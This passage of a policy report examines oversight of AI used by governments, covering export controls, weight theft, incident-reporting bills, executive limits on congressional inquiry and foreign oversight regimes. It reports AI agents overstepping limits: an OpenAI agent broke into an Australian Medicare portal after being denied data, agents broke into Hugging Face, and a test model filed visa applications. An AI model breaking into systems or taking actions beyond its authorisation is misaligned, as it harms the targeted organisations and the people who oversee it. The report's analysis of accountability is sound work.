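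On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered a narrow problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

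The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the wider controls on 30 June, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access (Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios report). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that, until Congress acts, American developers risk sudden suspension of their main products.

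The practical harm was small because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. It would have been much greater if a foreign health service or tax office had been running on the model. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, compares such dependence with Britain's reliance on the United States for its Trident nuclear missiles. A hosted model is more fragile in one way, because a user loses it as soon as the host blocks the account, whereas Britain would keep the missiles aboard its submarines for a time if American support ended.

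European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match models like Mythos, and proposed securing access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would have given little protection in June, because the company had to obey the order and commercial contracts commonly excuse suppliers when the law prevents them from performing. An agreement between governments could at least promise notice, reasons and time to switch to another system. An ally could also keep a less capable model on its own hardware as a backup.

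The American government also has a legitimate interest in being able to limit access quickly. If a model really can help foreign intelligence services break into American networks, the government cannot always give weeks of notice. But the June order treated a British hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service. An order limited to the users or functions of concern would have harmed allies much less.

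### Llama and the models anyone can download

An order like this works only while the developer controls the servers. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military, including its Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. The dataset was small, and the report did not show that any unit used the tool in operations.

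Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, and the company called the use unauthorised. But it could neither disable the copy nor expect a Chinese court to enforce its terms against the military, so the ban constrained only organisations that cared about complying with it. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on an index of general ability run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. The index covers many kinds of tasks, so the gap between the two models in finding software flaws could be larger or smaller.

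The Solicitors Journal article compares export controls on models with the American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the software was freely available abroad. It notes that frontier models differ because they run as a service and usually need a data centre. Neither obstacle would stop a foreign state that had downloaded a capable open model.

With an open model, a small agency defending its systems can scan its own code without showing it to a foreign company, and nobody can cut off its access. But the agency should not assume that newer versions will also be open. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial companies to keep publishing weights.

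### Theft of the weights

A developer may not know that someone has stolen its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer and sets out five security levels. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional criminals who attack easy targets. Level 3 should withstand crime syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should withstand most operations by the leading state hacking services, and level 5 should withstand the operations those states care about most. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies.

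Developers rarely publish an assessment against these levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so it was not claiming protection at levels 4 and 5. This is the company's own description, and it predates Mythos. Its defences may have improved since then, but a model that finds flaws in every major operating system is also a more attractive target.

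RAND researchers recommended limiting how many copies of the weights exist and how many people have access to them. Giving allies their own copies conflicts with this advice, because each new site has staff, suppliers and networks that a thief could exploit. If someone stole an ally's copy, the ally might be liable to the developer for breaking its security promises, but compensation would not recover the weights. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not require them to meet a particular level of security.

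### Deciding on one request

Suppose a water company with two million customers in an allied country asks an American developer for a restricted cyber model. The developer should first ask what the company needs the model for. If the company wants to check pump-control software written by a supplier, it may be better to give the supplier access instead, because the supplier's patches would protect every water company that uses the software. If the company wrote the code itself, a public model might find most of the flaws.

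If the company does need the restricted model, the developer should choose the most reversible form of access that will work. The company might ask for a copy of the weights because its control network has no internet connection. The developer could instead give named staff access for three months to a model on its own servers, and they could copy the code to a separate computer and send it from there. The developer would then see sensitive code, but that is a smaller risk than leaving a permanent copy of the model with a company that has little experience of protecting one.

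The company must also plan for losing access to the model, since the developer or the US government could end that access without warning. The company can interrupt a scan for a few weeks without much harm, but if it came to rely on the model to detect intruders day and night, it would need a replacement ready.

The company may also find flaws faster than it can fix them. If the model finds 400 flaws and the company has two engineers who each fix one a week, the work will take nearly four years. Until then, anyone who steals the list can use it to exploit the flaws that remain. The company would do better to scan the most exposed systems first and pause scanning while the engineers catch up.

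Finally, the contract should establish who is responsible if an employee uses the model to attack another company's network, or if a contractor shares a password. It should make the water company liable for its staff and contractors, and require the developer to keep logs and stop the misuse. It should also state which of them will warn the targeted company, how quickly, and who pays if neither can identify the culprit. The national water regulator can question the water company, but it may have no power over the American developer unless the contract gives it access to the developer's records.

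## Scrutiny from outside: legislatures, auditors, courts and the public record

The water company's regulator had authority over the company but no access to the developer's records. Most bodies that oversee the government's own use of AI also have some of the abilities they need but lack others. An overseer has to learn that a particular use occurred, obtain the records, understand them well enough to find the fault, and either impose consequences or pass the case to someone who can.

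The table shows how far American overseers usually meet these needs when a model runs on a classified network.

| Overseer | Learning of a use | Records | Technical skill | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | From the department's reports, or from insiders | Can issue subpoenas, but enforcement is slow | Small staff, few engineers | Can cut funds and change the law |
| Government Accountability Office | Usually after Congress requests a review | Legal right of access, weaker for intelligence work | Auditors and some engineers | Recommendations |
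| Pentagon inspector general | From complaints and its own audits | Broad access, which the Secretary can block in sensitive cases | Mostly investigators and auditors | Recommendations, referral to prosecutors |
| Pentagon testing office | If it oversees the programme | Test plans and results | High, with half the staff it had | Its report must come before full production of major weapons |
| Court | Only if someone sues | Can order disclosure, within the limits of state secrecy | Depends on the parties' experts | Binding orders |
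| Journalists and the public | From leaks and records requests | Often heavily redacted | Varies | None directly |
| Auditor hired by the developer | From the developer | Whatever the developer shows | Can be high | Depends on the contract |

The first column shows the biggest weakness, which is that most of these bodies learn about a use of AI from the department or company they are supposed to check.

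### The 2027 defence bills

Congress has the strongest powers in the table, and it often uses them through the annual defence authorisation bill. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it (Ferraro, 2026, *CMMC For AI?*). The framework protects models from dangers such as poisoned training data and tampering, but it gives Congress little information about how the Pentagon uses them.

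The House version of the 2027 bill would go further by creating a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If analysts reported faulty summaries to such a programme, someone could at least count them and notice a pattern. The committee that drafted the bill also wanted to get models into service faster, and its version included a "rapid deployment framework" for approving them, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

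The Senate committee's version of the FY2027 NDAA requires that people actually exercise judgement over the use of force. It also includes many reporting requirements on other subjects and would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Restricting travel is a crude penalty, but it affects officials personally, unlike most recommendations.

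Neither version had become law by early December. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill a week earlier and has not taken it up since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a larger package that might include the compromise, but he was still waiting for a final text (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Democratic-led committees start again.

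### Incident reports from the Pentagon's suppliers

A separate Senate bill would make the developers themselves report to the Pentagon. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. Including companies that use another company's model means the bill would cover large integrators as well as developers.

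These companies would have to describe their security measures, say who has access to the weights, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). After a report of an acute risk, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and there is no sign that it has advanced since.

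Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Her bill addresses only part of that complaint. The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, but Congress would learn little about how the Pentagon uses their models. For example, the bill would not require an office to report that it had profiled a city using a model with no security problems.

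Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, also still a proposal, does not depend on defence contracts. It would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days and give Commerce 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

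Legislators also need staff who can interpret such reports. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Senate Democrats are now debating whether to create a special committee on AI, which some incoming leaders of existing committees see as a complication (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

### Executive Order 14438

Committees can also question the companies directly. President Trump made this harder on 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers, by signing Executive Order 14438. The order requires a federal contractor to immediately notify the White House and its contracting agency of any congressional request about its communications or work with the executive branch. The contractor must also follow their instructions to withhold communications that they consider protected by executive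 privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. The order applies to subcontractors and to requests that were already pending. Contractors that disobey risk losing their contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*), and agencies must also consider barring them from future ones.

The White House describes the order as protection against "congressional overreach" and accuses some congressional leaders of harassing private companies. According to Mayer Brown, the order also gives practical reasons. Without coordination, the government might have to fight several lawsuits over the same request, and agencies might stop sharing sensitive information with contractors. The second reason has some force for AI, because a developer with cleared engineers may hold details of operations, and its lawyers are poorly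 placed to judge which details the president may keep confidential.

Jamie Raskin, who is likely to chair the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "unprecedented and blatantly unlawful". He argues that contractors paid with public money have a duty to answer Congress truthfully. According to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House*, the order does not define a congressional request, so a question from one member's office may count, and it has no detailed procedure for settling disagreements about privilege.

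If a House committee asked OpenAI for the "System Oversight" section of its Pentagon agreement, which the government redacted when it released the document, OpenAI would have to report the request at once. A signed contract is hard to describe as a confidential deliberation, so the privilege claim should be weak. But the order sets no deadline for the executive's review. The committee could issue a subpoena, and the company would then risk being held in contempt of Congress if it refused and losing its contracts if it complied. The Justice Department, which prosecutes contempt, is unlikely to charge a company for obeying the White House. The House could sue instead, but when it sued to question Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, it waited just over two years after the subpoena for his testimony.

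Congress also can't rely on officials for the same answers. Four days before the order, the White House counsel told agencies to seek approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has named contracts with private companies as a subject for oversight, so the committee may test the order early. A statute requiring the Secretary to pass on suppliers' incident reports would put Congress in a better position, because an executive order could not cancel that duty.

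### Auditors, inspectors and testers

The Government Accountability Office can question officials at length, as it did for its reviews of the Pentagon's responsible AI division. Its independence depends a good deal on its head, who serves a 15-year term. President Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, for the post. Government Executive quoted Ueland as saying "I'm not here as a plant" and reported that he promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run.

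Inspectors general sit inside departments but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand most of the department's records and take confidential complaints from staff. The Secretary may stop an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence to protect national security, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Pentagon inspector general's office still investigated Secretary Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal and published critical findings in December 2025. Hegseth declined to be interviewed, and the office could not punish him.

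The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has the technical skill that most overseers lack. Congress created it in 1983 because the armed services had been evaluating their own weapons. It tests whether equipment works in realistic conditions and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and he expected the cuts to save over $300 million a year.

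The services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer people to challenge the results just as the department was buying models that are unusually hard to test. The office also concentrates on major weapons programmes, so it might never review a language model that the Pentagon buys under a prototype agreement and updates every few months.

### Courts and records requests

Courts can compel answers, and the two Anthropic cases produced sworn accounts of Claude Gov that no committee had obtained. Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it. People profiled by a secret system usually cannot show that they were. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was probably intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to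 four because the challengers could not show that interception was "certainly impending". Even a claimant with evidence may lose if the government persuades the judge that a trial would expose state secrets.

The Freedom of Information Act avoids part of this problem because a requester does not need to have suffered harm. The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology used it to get the AI contracts. An agency has to cite an exemption for what it withholds, and a judge can read the withheld text in private. But judges rarely overrule officials on classification. In 2019 the Supreme Court also made it easier for agencies to withhold commercial information that a company normally keeps private, so a supplier can often ask the agency to withhold contract terms.

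The lawsuit was still valuable because it revealed that the Pentagon had asked for "minimal refusal rates", and the government's changing explanations of that document were also informative. But contracts record only what the parties agreed to. To find out what an analyst asked a model on a given day, a reporter would need the logs, which are classified, and the agency may refuse even to confirm that they exist.

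### Employees who report abuses

Overseers often need an insider to tell them where to look. Federal law forbids defence contractors from punishing employees who tell an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office or a member of Congress about illegal conduct or serious mismanagement related to a contract. A cleared reviewer who finds unlawful profiles in a log can therefore report them lawfully. The protection does not cover leaks of classified material.

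Executive Order 14438 adds uncertainty because, as Mayer Brown points out, it does not address these protections. If the reviewer approaches a committee on her own initiative, she is not answering a congressional request. But if the committee's staff then ask her employer for the log, the employer must tell the White House, and her superiors may work out who complained. An inspector general is a safer first contact, provided the inspector is independent and can open the inquiry.

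### The Accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

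External audits can work even when the company pays for them, as in finance, but American financial auditors answer to a regulator that inspects their work and can fine them. The reported terms of the Accord contain nothing comparable. The terms also concern the companies' own controls, so an auditor could approve everything a developer does without learning anything about how a military command uses the developer's model.

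Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more demanding promise. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see a model before its release and watch how the developer's staff use it, which would help against some of the dangers described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But they would have no better view into a classified network than the developer has.

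The clearest example of such scrutiny in practice came before these commitments, in August, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. That incident was already public when METR examined it. An auditor or embedded evaluator will face a harder test when it tries to publish something the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

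The administration has since taken a firmer line on disclosure. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force called reporting and fixing incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article mentions no sanctions or way to check compliance. It does describe one disclosure, in which Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none.

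### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what happens when the timing of a disclosure is left to the company. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching public medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, read internal program files and created a test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

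Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from government emails and text messages:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, agency staff noticed the email during a daily check.
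- On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability.
- The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Both sides were slow, but OpenAI's delay was much longer. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one in the Senate bill, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed, because such deadlines run from discovery. To notice sooner, the company would have had to monitor its agents as they worked.

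On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during tests, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

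The hearing met most of Bovens's conditions for accountability. The company explained itself, legislators asked questions, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Parliament also improved the public record. The emails behind the timeline were released on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them.

Consequences have come more slowly. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a bill next year that would include mandatory reporting and a regulator with "significant penalties", according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that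 this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that cites the *Guardian*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a reporting law.

In this case the government was the victim and the developer held the records. On a classified network, the government holds the records and may be the one misusing the system, and none of the proposed reporting laws described here would clearly require it to disclose the misuse.

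### Europe's exemption and Britain's commissioners

The EU's AI Act leaves this gap open because it exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when the supplier or user is a private company working for a state. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, a point governments insisted on during the negotiations. The exemption ends if the use changes, so if an army lends its analysis software to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. A developer that also sells its model to the public must still meet the Act's requirements for the public version.

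National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to exempt systems. But these systems do not have to meet the Act's requirements for logs, registration and human oversight, so a person harmed by one has fewer records to rely on. Critics also fear that governments will stretch the label "national security" to cover domestic surveillance.

Britain, which is outside the EU, has stronger oversight of one kind of use. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency generally needs a warrant to keep and examine a large dataset mostly about people of no intelligence interest, such as the location records of a million city residents. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge serving as a commissioner must approve it. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies and publishes annual reports, and a panel of technical experts advises it.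 The rules are looser for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, but a year of someone's movements would be hard to put in that category.

Britain also has a tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies without requiring complainants to prove they were spied on. In 2015 it found that the rules under which British agencies received communications collected by the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about its safeguards. Civil liberties groups brought that case after Snowden's leak, so even under this system the challenge depended on an insider revealing the practice. The warrant requirement for datasets also covers only the intelligence agencies, and would not apply to an army unit that used a model to choose targets.
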